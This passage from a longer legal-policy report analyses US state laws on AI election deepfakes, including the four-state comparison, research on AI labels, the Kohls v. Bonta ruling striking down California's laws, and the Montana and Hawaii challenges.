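Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a bill-by-bill record last updated on June 15, 2026, lists 31 states with such laws. It excludes Hawaii, where a court struck down the law, and Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) also counted 31 states that June, but its list includes Hawaii, so the matching totals are a coincidence. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported in August that 29 of the NCSL's 31 states had laws in effect and that courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's. The figure was still 31 in November, when Powers Gardner and Cleland criticized the trend in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (2026).

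Texas and California passed the first of these laws in 2019, and most other states followed in 2024 or later. Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont enacted theirs in the first half of 2026.

Most legislatures chose to require labels rather than ban deepfakes. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) reports that the NCSL classed 28 of the 31 states as requiring AI labels. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibit certain deepfakes even with a label. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Oregon as a fourth state with a ban, but Oregon officials are enforcing its law as a label requirement.

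The laws also differ in whose ads they cover and when. Louisiana's label law excludes candidates for federal office, so a fake video of a congressional candidate needs no label there. Most of the laws that apply only before an election cover the last 90 days, but Texas's covers 30 and California's covers 120. Maryland's ban applies all year.

Some states require the government to prove an intent to deceive, but in others it is enough that the distributor should have known the content was fake. Most states exempt news organizations and online platforms. They also protect satire, either with an express exemption or by covering only fakes that a reasonable person would believe.

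In most states the candidate in the deepfake can sue whoever paid for it, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). California let anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Wiley also describes laws that give people a right over their own voice and likeness. A candidate can use this right against an unauthorized imitation, although some states exempt political campaigns.

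### Four states' laws compared

Texas banned election deepfakes in 2019, in two short subsections of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*. Minnesota passed a wider ban in 2023 and amended it in 2024. The current text is the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*. California enacted two laws in September 2024, and a federal court later struck down both. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) regulated people who distribute deepfakes, and its *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), known as AB 2655, regulated the platforms that carry them. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025), known as SB 25, requires labels on election deepfakes.

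The second column gives the rule in Section 30124(a). Comparing it with the state's column shows the gap that each state clause fills.

| Clause | Section 30124(a) | Texas | Minnesota | California | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Candidates, their employees and agents | Anyone | Anyone | AB 2839: anyone. AB 2655: large platforms | Anyone "working in an official election capacity" who pays for or sponsors the content |
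| What it covers | A false claim to act for another candidate or party | Video of a real person doing something that did not happen | Realistic video, audio or images of speech or conduct that did not happen | Realistic fakes of candidates, officials or voting equipment | Realistic fakes of a candidate, officeholder or party |
| State of mind | Fraudulent | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence an election | Knowledge or recklessness about the fake, and intent to injure a candidate or influence an election | Knowledge or recklessness | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake, which by definition is meant to injure a reputation or deceive a voter |
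| When | All year | 30 days before an election | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting starts | 120 days before an election, and 60 days after it for some content | Within 60 days of the start of voting |
| Does an AI label make the fake lawful? | Disputed | No express exemption | No | AB 2839: only for satire and for candidates' fakes of themselves | Yes |
| Satire | Lawful if nobody means to deceive | No express exemption | No express exemption | AB 2839: exempt only with a label. AB 2655: exempt | Exempt |
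| Who can enforce it | The FEC and the Justice Department | Prosecutors | Prosecutors, the person depicted and injured candidates | AB 2839: anyone who saw the fake, candidates, committees and election officials. AB 2655: candidates, officials and government lawyers | The candidate or party, a state commissioner and prosecutors |

Suppose that two weeks before the election, a super PAC independent of Jones runs the fake clip of Smith admitting to a bribe, with an accurate disclaimer but no AI label. Part (a) doesn't apply to the super PAC. In Texas, the super PAC commits a crime if it made the clip to deceive people. In Minnesota, it commits a crime if it knew the clip was fake and wanted to influence the election. Under AB 2839, any Californian who watched the clip could have sued. In Montana, the super PAC could avoid liability by adding a label.

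If a private citizen made the clip and posted it for free, the results in Texas, Minnesota and California would be the same. SB 25 probably would not apply, because the citizen is unlikely to be working in an official election capacity. SB 25 does not define that phrase, so a super PAC might argue that it isn't working in that capacity either.

### Two separate gaps in Texas

Section 30124(a) is limited in both the people and the conduct it covers. Texas had largely filled the first gap long before deepfakes. Its code already made it a crime for anyone, not only a candidate, to misrepresent their identity in a campaign communication in order to influence an election. A neighboring clause forbids anyone to misrepresent the source of such a communication, although TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024) notes that a court held that clause unconstitutional. Neither offense covers an honestly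 attributed ad that contains a fabricated confession. Texas's 2019 deepfake law does, because it applies to the content of a video rather than its apparent source.

The Texas law is narrow in other ways. It covers only video, so it would not have covered Steve Kramer's call in a cloned Biden voice. The offender must create the video and cause its publication, so someone who only shares it is protected. The law can apply to the political action committee behind the deepfake of James Talarico singing, but prosecutors would have to show that the committee published it within 30 days of an election and made it to deceive. Intent to deceive would be hard to prove for a song parody.

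### Minnesota's second attempt

Minnesota's original law applied to anyone who knew or should have known that an item was a deepfake, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024). Someone who carelessly forwarded a convincing clip could therefore have committed a crime. The 2024 amendment requires knowledge or reckless disregard instead.

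A first offense normally carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a second within five years carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A state or local candidate convicted under the law also forfeits the nomination or office. Forfeiture is a much stronger deterrent than a fine that a campaign could treat as an advertising cost, but it doesn't apply to candidates for Congress, even though the ban covers deepfakes in their races.

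The law excludes fakes that depend on a human impersonator's skill. A campaign could therefore hire a mimic to record an invented confession without violating this law, as long as the recording relied mainly on the mimic. Using a cloned voice to say the same words would be a crime. Both recordings would deceive voters equally, so the distinction makes sense only if legislators were mainly worried that software makes such fakes cheap and easy to produce.

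### The trouble with defining AI

Powers Gardner and Cleland argue that a technology-specific law will cover either too little or too much. If legislators define AI narrowly, a dishonest campaign can switch to a tool the law doesn't cover, but if they define it broadly, the law may apply to ordinary photo editing.

The four states mostly avoided the narrow definition. The Texas clause doesn't mention AI, Minnesota's refers to "technical means", and California's covered anything digitally created or modified. Montana's definition of a deepfake includes content made with "other digital technology". All four laws depend mainly on whether the result is a realistic falsehood, so they are less technology-specific than they look. Such broad definitions risk covering too much, which California's AB 2839 partly addressed by excluding minor changes, such as adjusting an image's brightness or removing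 background noise.

AB 2839 also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. Part (a) misses most of these because they need not damage a particular candidate. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that during California's June 2026 primary, someone had used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting to support claims of fraud. By then the state could no longer enforce AB 2839.

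### Duties on platforms

AB 2655 applied to websites and apps with at least a million users in California. When a resident reported a post, the platform had to reply within 36 hours. If a harmful fake of a candidate met the law's tests, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours and then remove any copies. Some other election fakes needed only a label stating that the media "has been manipulated and is not authentic".

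A platform can protect far more viewers than a lawsuit against one poster can, and it can act even when nobody knows who the poster is. But AB 2655 gave platforms 72 hours to act. Kramer's calls went out two days before New Hampshire voted, and a platform that received a similar fake that close to an election could have complied after the polls closed. The law exempted satire without requiring a label, so the platform's staff would also have had to decide within the 72 hours whether a post was satire.

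A federal court struck down AB 2655 in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Most states had already chosen not to regulate platforms. SB 25 expressly exempts them for content that other people provide, as did AB 2839. A Vermont bill that would have imposed duties on platforms failed in May 2026. The state laws have therefore restricted speakers much more than the websites that spread their content.

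### Oregon investigates Jonathan Lockwood

The best-documented attempt to enforce one of these laws is in Oregon, which has required AI labels on campaign ads since 2024. Jonathan Lockwood lost the May 2026 Republican primary for a congressional seat there. During the primary, he posted a series of unlabelled AI videos about Representative Janelle Bynum, the Democrat who held the seat. In one, Bynum hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, Bynum, with claws, and Governor Tina Kotek, with glowing red eyes, threaten children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. The ritual video had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by July.

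On May 15, Mary Doyle, a Democrat running in a different congressional district, asked the secretary of state's office to investigate. If the office concludes that Lockwood broke the law, it can take him to court, where he could face a fine of up to $10,000. VanderHart (2026), in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*, reported that the inquiry was still open on July 9.

Lockwood denies breaking the law and has cited its exemption for satire. He may not need the exemption, because the law covers only a depiction that "a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual". Nobody is likely to believe that the video of the governor with glowing eyes is real. The state has a slightly better case with the locker-room video, which shows something that could physically happen, but Bynum wears an exaggerated McDonald's uniform in it and the doors swing unnaturally. Commenters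 quickly recognized both videos as AI-generated.

The narrow reading of part (a) would protect Lockwood, because he posted the videos on his own campaign's account. The Oregon law does not depend on who viewers think is speaking, but a case under it can still fail if the videos count as satire.

Complaints may also tend to target obvious fakes rather than the subtle ones the law was written for. A rival can see at once that a video of a demonic governor is AI-made and unlabelled, but someone complaining about a subtle fake of a candidate's voice has to prove that the candidate never spoke the words. Oregon's only other open inquiry in July was also far from the typical deepfake attack, since it concerned a county commission candidate who may have used AI-generated images of herself.

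About seven in ten of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified by early September 2026 had no AI label, although some ran where no label was required. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the missing labels partly to the patchwork of state laws.

### What an AI label does to viewers

A label could stop voters from believing that a candidate said something the candidate never said, and it could discourage campaigns from making such fakes. EPIC, a privacy group, emphasizes the first benefit, arguing that people who know a clip is a deepfake are better able to check the facts behind it. But most research on political ads has measured how labels affect the candidate who runs the labeled ad.

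In 2024, Scott Brennen and his colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates. Some ads had the label that Michigan requires, some had Florida's and some had none, as Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, people who saw a label found the candidate behind the ad less trustworthy and less appealing. The effect was larger for attack ads. In a real race, party loyalty might reduce it.

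A later experiment tested the effect of the label separately from the effect of using AI. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants made two versions of an ad for a mock mayoral race, in which a candidate promoted himself and criticized his opponent. One version used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions, and the other used no AI. Different groups saw each version with or without a label stating that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad, and recorded their reactions as they watched.

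Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval fell sharply when an AI label appeared, even on the ad made without AI. The label made viewers more attentive but also more skeptical. Large type reduced trust more, while many people missed the label in small type. The consultants involved have an interest in lighter rules, and the published account gives no sample size, so the exact strength of the effect is uncertain. The ad without AI is still a useful control, because it had nothing artificial for viewers to detect and they were therefore reacting to the label itself.

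Neither experiment tested the most important case, a fabricated statement by an opponent. The closest evidence comes from two 2025 experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. The Kansas Press Association article reports that labels made people less likely to believe the posts' claims. Labels that said only that the content was AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share or otherwise engage with it. In other research, people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true.

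*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which labels did not make AI-generated messages less persuasive. This is weaker evidence against labeling deepfakes than it may seem, because an argument can be just as good if a computer wrote it, but a recording of a confession is worthless as evidence once people know it is fake.

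Labels probably do inform some viewers, but they also penalize the sponsor. That penalty is fair when a campaign has invented an opponent's confession, but a campaign that used AI only to improve its own candidate's voice-over may lose trust without having misled anyone. Legislators can reduce that problem by requiring labels only on false depictions, as Montana did. Montana's label must warn that the content "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". On video, it must stay readable throughout and fill at least 4 percent of the picture's height. California's AB 2355, a separate law for political committees, requires a vaguer label stating that AI generated or "substantially altered" the ad, so viewers can't tell from it whether the events shown happened.

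Weak enforcement makes the incentives worse. A candidate who labels an AI ad loses trust, while one who omits the label avoids that loss and may never face an inquiry. Because so many AI ads are unlabelled, voters also can't assume that a clip without a label is real. In April 2025, NCSL staff told Vermont's legislators that it was unclear whether labels work, that the measured effects were small, and that a label might hurt the campaign using it (Underhill and Kuckuk, *Deepfakes in Elections*, 2025). Vermont enacted its law in March 2026.

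## Why did a federal court strike down California's election deepfake laws?

A federal court struck down California's two election deepfake laws for different reasons in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a group of cases that began with a parody of Kamala Harris. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento ruled that AB 2839, which let people sue over deepfakes, violated the First Amendment. He ruled that AB 2655, which made large platforms remove or label deepfakes, conflicted with Section 230, and he did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

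### The parody that started the case

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", released a fake ad for Vice President Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. It mixed real audio of her speeches with an AI imitation of her voice. The fake Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and said she had learned from "the ultimate deep state puppet". Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk shared the video the same day on X, which he owns, and his post drew more than 100 million views.

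Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal". On September 17 he signed both laws and announced that he had made the video illegal in California, according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and its secretary of state the same day. Newsom's comments were awkward for the state because its lawyers would later argue that the law generally did not restrict parody.

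AB 2839 took effect immediately, so Mendez considered it first. On October 2 he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while a case continues. He wrote in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024) that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". He blocked all of it except a rule on spoken labels for audio. California did not appeal, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

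The satirical website the Babylon Bee, the California blogger Kelly Chang Rickert, and the platforms X and Rumble also joined the litigation as challengers. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the parties agreed in January 2025 to pause AB 2655 as well.

### Which lies the First Amendment protects

The dispute over AB 2839 depended largely on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against lying about military decorations. Six justices voted to strike down the law. They disagreed about the proper test, but all rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection just because it is false.

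The government can still punish many lies that cause a recognized kind of harm or benefit the liar, including fraud, defamation, perjury and posing as a government official. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, reasoned that political lies are more likely to change what people do. But he thought prosecuting them was also more dangerous, because the prosecution could itself change the outcome of an election. Justice Samuel Alito would have upheld the medals law, but in his dissent he too warned against making the state "the arbiter of truth" in some fields. Mendez quoted that warning and applied it to elections.

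Federal appeals courts soon used *Alvarez* against older state bans on campaign lies. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota ban on knowingly or recklessly false statements about ballot measures. Anyone could file a complaint, and the judges expected political opponents to use complaints against each other. They called replying to a false claim the "tried and true buffer and elixir" for political speech, which Mendez quoted in 2024.

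The Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016). An anti-abortion group had planned a billboard claiming that Representative Steve Driehaus's vote for the Affordable Care Act was a vote for taxpayer-funded abortion, and Driehaus complained to the state elections commission. The court objected that Ohio's law covered trivial falsehoods, did not screen out frivolous complaints, and might not produce a decision before the election. That delay could leave an honest candidate under accusation on election day or allow a dishonest one to win before the commission ruled.

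A 1931 North Carolina law made it a crime to spread false "derogatory reports" about candidates. In *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), the Fourth Circuit found it probably unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that even if the law applied only to defamation, the legislature could not single out defamation of candidates.

These older bans covered false statements in any form, while AB 2839 covered only realistic digital fakes. California hoped this difference would persuade the court to uphold the law.

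### Why AB 2839 faced strict scrutiny

California accepted that AB 2839 regulated speech by its content, since it covered only false depictions of certain subjects, such as candidates and voting machines. That was enough to trigger strict scrutiny. In the court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Mendez added that the law favored some viewpoints and some speakers. It punished fakes likely to hurt a candidate but not fakes likely to help one. Candidates could post labelled fakes of themselves, and broadcasters could air labelled fakes, but a label protected most other people only if the fake was satire.

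The finding on viewpoint had the largest consequences. California wanted Mendez to weigh the law's lawful uses against its unlawful ones, which is how courts usually judge a First Amendment challenge to an entire statute. He replied that a law that discriminates by viewpoint is invalid in every use, even when applied to speech the state could otherwise punish.

This part of the ruling is open to question, because defamation law also punishes only falsehoods that hurt someone, and courts do not treat that as viewpoint discrimination. But defamation law exists to protect reputations, whereas California said it was protecting voters. A fake that shows a candidate rescuing a child can deceive voters as much as one that shows the candidate taking a bribe, but AB 2839 did not cover the rescue.

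California also argued that much of what the law covered was defamation or fraud, which states may punish. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) pointed out that the law required actual malice, as defamation suits by public figures do. It added that a candidate who deceives voters gains votes from the lie.

Mendez answered that AB 2839 went well beyond fraud and defamation. It required only that harm be "reasonably likely", and it counted harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as to reputation. He defined fraud as requiring that someone relied on the lie and suffered an injury. Only the person defamed can sue for defamation, but anyone who saw a fake could sue under AB 2839, even over a repost. He thought this would invite malicious suits, as the Minnesota and Ohio complaint systems had.

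### Why the state's interest was not enough

Mendez agreed that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections. He cited research suggesting that deepfakes can affect whether people vote and whether they trust the result, as well as Steve Kramer's robocalls. But the state also had to protect that interest in the least restrictive way, and it lost because he thought it had passed over several milder options.

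The judge wrote that California could have punished only lies that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters, or only false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also have let only injured candidates sue, or paid for public education about AI. Candidates could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.

A law limited to voting procedures might cover a call like Kramer's, but it would not cover a fake of a candidate accepting a bribe, which California's legislators gave as an example when they passed AB 2839. Mendez was in effect telling the state to rely on defamation suits and other people's replies to deal with that kind of fake.

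California's best response was that rebuttals work badly against deepfakes. A fake can reach millions of people before anyone debunks it, and some fakes circulate in private groups and encrypted messages where neither officials nor fact-checkers see them. The state's expert also called deepfakes "sticky" because they keep influencing people who know they are fake. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, and to Grok, an AI chatbot, as tools that were already correcting false claims on a large scale. Judge Mendez held that California had to prove such alternatives would fail and had not done so.

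The challengers' evidence does not rebut all of the state's arguments. A correction posted on X does not appear in an encrypted chat, and a quick correction may still come too late for a fake posted on the eve of an election. But the state's argument that fakes keep influencing people who know they are fake is hard to reconcile with AB 2839, which allowed satirical fakes to circulate if they were labeled. If the argument is right, a label should do little good.

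The state also distinguished fabricated footage from false assertions. Whether a senator "supports open borders" is partly a matter of opinion, but whether she said certain words on camera can usually be established. In the state's view, a judge applying AB 2839 would therefore not have to rule on political arguments. Mendez never fully answered this point. He treated digital fakes as successors to newspaper advertisements and political cartoons, and wrote that free speech principles do not change with technology.

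However, a judge applying AB 2839 would have had to decide both whether the words were real and whether the fake was likely to harm a candidate's prospects. Mendez imagined an AI video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please her supporters and put off everyone else. He held that the law was unconstitutionally vague because people could not tell in advance which fakes it covered.

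The state's lawyers also had trouble classifying the Harris video that started the case. They argued that AB 2839 mostly did not cover parody, such as a *Saturday Night Live* sketch, because it applied only to fakes that a reasonable person would take for authentic. But in 2024 they had written that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real, and at the August 2025 hearing they would not say whether the law covered it. Mendez also found that ordinary people had mistaken some of the challengers' other videos for real ones.

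### The label on parody

A satirist who worried about being taken literally could add a label stating that the video had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The label had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as the largest other text, so it would have filled the frame of Kohls's video.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers post government-written notices. California compared its parody label to campaign finance disclosures, which courts judge more leniently. Mendez rejected the comparison and applied strict scrutiny, writing that a mandatory label on satire "would kill the joke". In 2024 he had found that the label would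 also fail the more lenient test because of its size.

His two orders do not rule out every AI label. In 2024 he wrote that labelling requirements could be constitutional "if narrowly tailored enough", and he left in place an audio rule that required only a spoken notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes. He struck down that rule in 2025 because it applied only to candidates' fakes of themselves.

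California also offered to drop the type-size requirement for satire. Mendez replied that, with the rest of the law gone, the state would then require labels on jokes but not on more harmful fakes. By that logic, a modest label on all deceptive fakes would have a better chance of surviving than a huge one on satire. But a court could still strike it down, because Mendez also held that strict scrutiny applies whenever the government compels noncommercial speech.

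### Section 230 and the duty on platforms

Mendez struck down AB 2655 because of Section 230, not free speech. He announced at the August 5 hearing that "the entire statute is preempted", as the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reported. Section 230 protects a website or app from state-law claims that treat it as the publisher of something another person provided. Nobody disputed that X and Rumble are such services or that their users post the deepfakes, but the parties disagreed about whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers.

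Judge Mendez decided that Section 230 overrode the duties California had placed on platforms. He reasoned that taking down a post is a publisher's decision, and that adding a label is similar to editing because it changes how the post appears. The duty to let users report fakes depended on the duties to remove and label them. The reporting duty also conflicted with another clause of Section 230, which protects services that offer tools for restricting objectionable material.

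Suppose a user posts the fake clip of Smith admitting to a bribe. Section 230 does not protect the user, so Smith can sue that person for defamation. But under Mendez's ruling, a state cannot give Smith the right to force the platform to remove the clip.

On appeal, California has argued that AB 2655 leaves a platform no editorial choice. Because the platform must remove any post that meets the law's definition, California says, it is obeying the law and not acting as a publisher. X Corp. replies that this reverses the purpose of Section 230, because Congress wanted platforms to make these decisions without the threat of state lawsuits.

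Precedent favors X because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has applied the immunity where a platform could avoid liability only by removing users' posts. California's argument also does not account for how much judgment is needed to comply with the law. Someone at the platform would have to decide whether a post was satire and whether it was likely to harm a candidate.

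AB 2655 required platforms to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find copies of fakes they had removed, although California also argues that platforms only had to respond to reports, not search for fakes. Mendez was also concerned that the law covered too many candidates for any platform to know everything they had said. It covered at least 866 in the 2026 elections. He expected platforms to take down lawful posts because they could be sued under AB 2655 for removing too little but faced no penalty under it for removing too much.

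The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X and Rumble. California separately agreed not to enforce the law against any other service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and Mendez approved that agreement in the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025).

Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on Section 230 alone, so he did not decide whether the First Amendment ever allows a government to order a platform to remove a deceptive deepfake. The question matters because Congress can amend Section 230 but cannot override the First Amendment by statute. His opinion on AB 2839 suggests that he would be skeptical of such an order, since the two laws defined deceptive content in almost the same words. However, AB 2655 avoided one of AB 2839's defects because it exempted satire without requiring a label.

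Section 230 may also become a more expensive defense. In August 2026, in a separate case between California and Meta, a Ninth Circuit panel held that a platform cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it immunity. Cope (2026) warned in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that platforms will have to go through long and costly lawsuits first. That expense gives platforms more reason to remove disputed posts.

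### What happened on appeal

California appealed the AB 2655 judgment on September 19, 2025, and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The challengers answered in March, supported by eleven outside briefs, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X. No decision from the Ninth Circuit is publicly known as of early December 2026. If the court throws out the judgment, California's promise to leave other platforms alone also ends. Some of the challengers have asked the court to uphold the judgment on First Amendment grounds instead, so the appeal could produce a ruling on free speech.

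No appeal of the AB 2839 ruling is publicly known, and the arguments before the Ninth Circuit concern AB 2655. The AB 2839 ruling therefore stands, but its effect is limited. Other courts may find a trial judge's decision persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Mendez's final order also bars only state officials from enforcing the law, and only against Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. In principle, a voter who saw someone else's deepfake could still sue under AB 2839 in a California court.

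### Consequences for Section 30124

Mendez's reasoning makes the broad reading of Section 30124(a) harder to defend. The two readings differ on an ad in which Jones's campaign runs the fake clip of Smith with an accurate disclaimer but no AI label. On the narrow reading, part (a) punishes candidates for lying about whom they speak for. That is close to posing as a government official, a kind of lie the *Alvarez* opinions distinguished from falsehood in general. On the broad reading, part (a) would punish Jones for a false depiction that damages Smith, which is much closer to what AB 2839 did.

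The FEC would have some advantages that California lacked. Part (a) requires fraud, and a viewer cannot simply sue the campaign over an ad. Public Citizen's proposal also exempted attack ads that carried an AI label, while AB 2839 did not. A court could see that exemption as the milder alternative that Mendez found missing from California's law.

Part (a) would still have other problems. It applies only to "damaging" matters, which Mendez would probably consider viewpoint discrimination. It restricts candidates but not super PACs, whose fakes deceive voters just as well. Mendez refused to treat AB 2839 as a fraud law partly because AB 2839 did not require that anyone rely on the falsehood or be injured by it, and the FEC's lawyers have argued that part (a) does not require this either.

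The broad reading could also cover more than AB 2839, which applied only to digital audio and images. If part (a) applied to invented quotations in leaflets, it would look much like the Ohio and North Carolina bans that the appeals courts rejected.

Mendez's ruling would mainly give a court interpreting Section 30124 another reason to choose the narrow reading and avoid the constitutional dispute, though it would not bind that court. The ruling also supports the warning about strict scrutiny that Sean Cooksey gave weeks before the 2024 injunction.

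## Have narrower state laws fared better in court?

No court is known to have upheld an election deepfake law. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's in January 2026, and another partly blocked Montana's that September, even though both laws, unlike California's AB 2839, allowed any deepfake that carried the required label. Minnesota can still enforce its stricter ban because the courts there have ruled only on who can sue and how soon they must act, not on whether the ban violates free speech.

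### Altered photographs in Montana

Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator in Montana, coordinates advertising for the political committee Accountability in State Government. Before the 2026 primary, the committee mailed AI-altered photographs of three candidates to criticize their voting records. Two candidates appeared with pride flags and pins showing preferred pronouns. The third, criticized for a vote to raise the gas tax, held a gas pump that poured out dollar bills, with the price listed as an "Arm" and a "Leg". Bartel did not add the AI label that the state's 2025 law, SB 25, requires.

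Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, who wrote to the committee that he was investigating (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). Bartel's lawyers noted that such complaints can lead to civil penalties, then misdemeanor and eventually felony prosecution (Monforton and Schulman, 2026, *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). A candidate can also sue for up to $10,000 without proving any loss.

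Bartel sued in May. On August 20, the day before the hearing, Gallus said that the mailers were satire, which SB 25 exempts, and that he would dismiss all three complaints (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026)). Judge Susan Watters ruled on September 16 that this did not end the case. Bartel planned more mailers for the general election, and Watters considered his fear of enforcement legitimate because of the earlier complaints and Gallus's response to them, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026).

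Watters found that SB 25 restricts speech by content and viewpoint and probably violates the First Amendment. But her preliminary injunction protects only Bartel and his committee, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else while the suit continues. She cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted court orders that benefit people who are not parties to a case.

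### Why the label did not save Montana's law

SB 25's main sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, defended it as modest. "It just requires disclosure," she said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*. The law did avoid several features of AB 2839 that Judge Mendez had criticized. It exempted satire without requiring a label on it, and it did not let strangers sue.

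In other ways SB 25 was harsher than AB 2839. It made violations a crime, covered sponsors who were merely careless, and didn't require that the deepfake be likely to hurt anyone. Montana's loss is therefore an imperfect test of whether careful drafting can save such a law.

Watters accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but held that SB 25 was not narrowly tailored to it. Bartel's lawyers had given her several grounds for this, and she may not have accepted them all. They argued that the legislature had ignored milder options, since candidates can answer a fake or sue for defamation, the state can teach people to recognize fakes, and Montana already makes it a crime to interfere with a voter.

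The last of these is the weakest. The Montana crime involves force, threats, restraint or undue influence, so it would not cover a fake confession to taking a bribe. *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026) notes that New Hampshire had charged Steve Kramer with voter suppression over the fake Biden calls, but does not mention that a jury had acquitted him 14 months earlier.

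The lawyers' argument about replies was stronger, partly because the state did little to contest it. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, had written that reasonable people can tell in the "vast majority of cases" whether something is a deepfake. The lawyers answered that, if so, a reply should work well. Knudsen's claim may be true of officials who can compare a mailer with the original photograph, but less true of voters who only glance at the mailer. He would have needed evidence about those voters, and the legislature had gathered little. Ellis told a committee in January 2025 that she had "not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana".

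The label's wording caused another problem because it comments on the ad's content. Montana compared the label to the disclaimers that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United* (2010), but those tell voters who paid for an ad. The gas-pump mailer would have had to state that it "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", next to an accurate claim about a vote on the gas tax. A reader could easily conclude that the claim about the vote was false.

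Bartel's lawyers also argued that the law allowed flattering deepfakes and restricted hostile ones, and said that Knudsen did not dispute this. He had some basis for disputing it, because SB 25 covers content intended to injure a reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter", according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A campaign that fakes a picture of its own candidate rescuing a child also means to deceive voters. A legislature could remove the doubt by deleting the words about reputation and keeping those about deception. The law would then be more neutral, but it would also restrict more speech, which makes narrow tailoring harder to prove.

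### Hawaii's ban on creating a risk

Hawaii's Act 191, enacted in 2024, restricted "materially deceptive media" about candidates from February to November of an election year unless it carried a label. The Babylon Bee and a political commentator challenged the law, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down at the end of January 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Unlike the Montana order, this was the trial court's final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. The law was still blocked in August.

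Park held that Act 191 discriminated by content and by speaker, so it had to pass strict scrutiny. The state could not defend it as a law against defamation or fraud, because such laws usually require actual harm. Act 191 required only that a person recklessly disregard the "risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes Park as calling that risk "speculative and unquantifiable".

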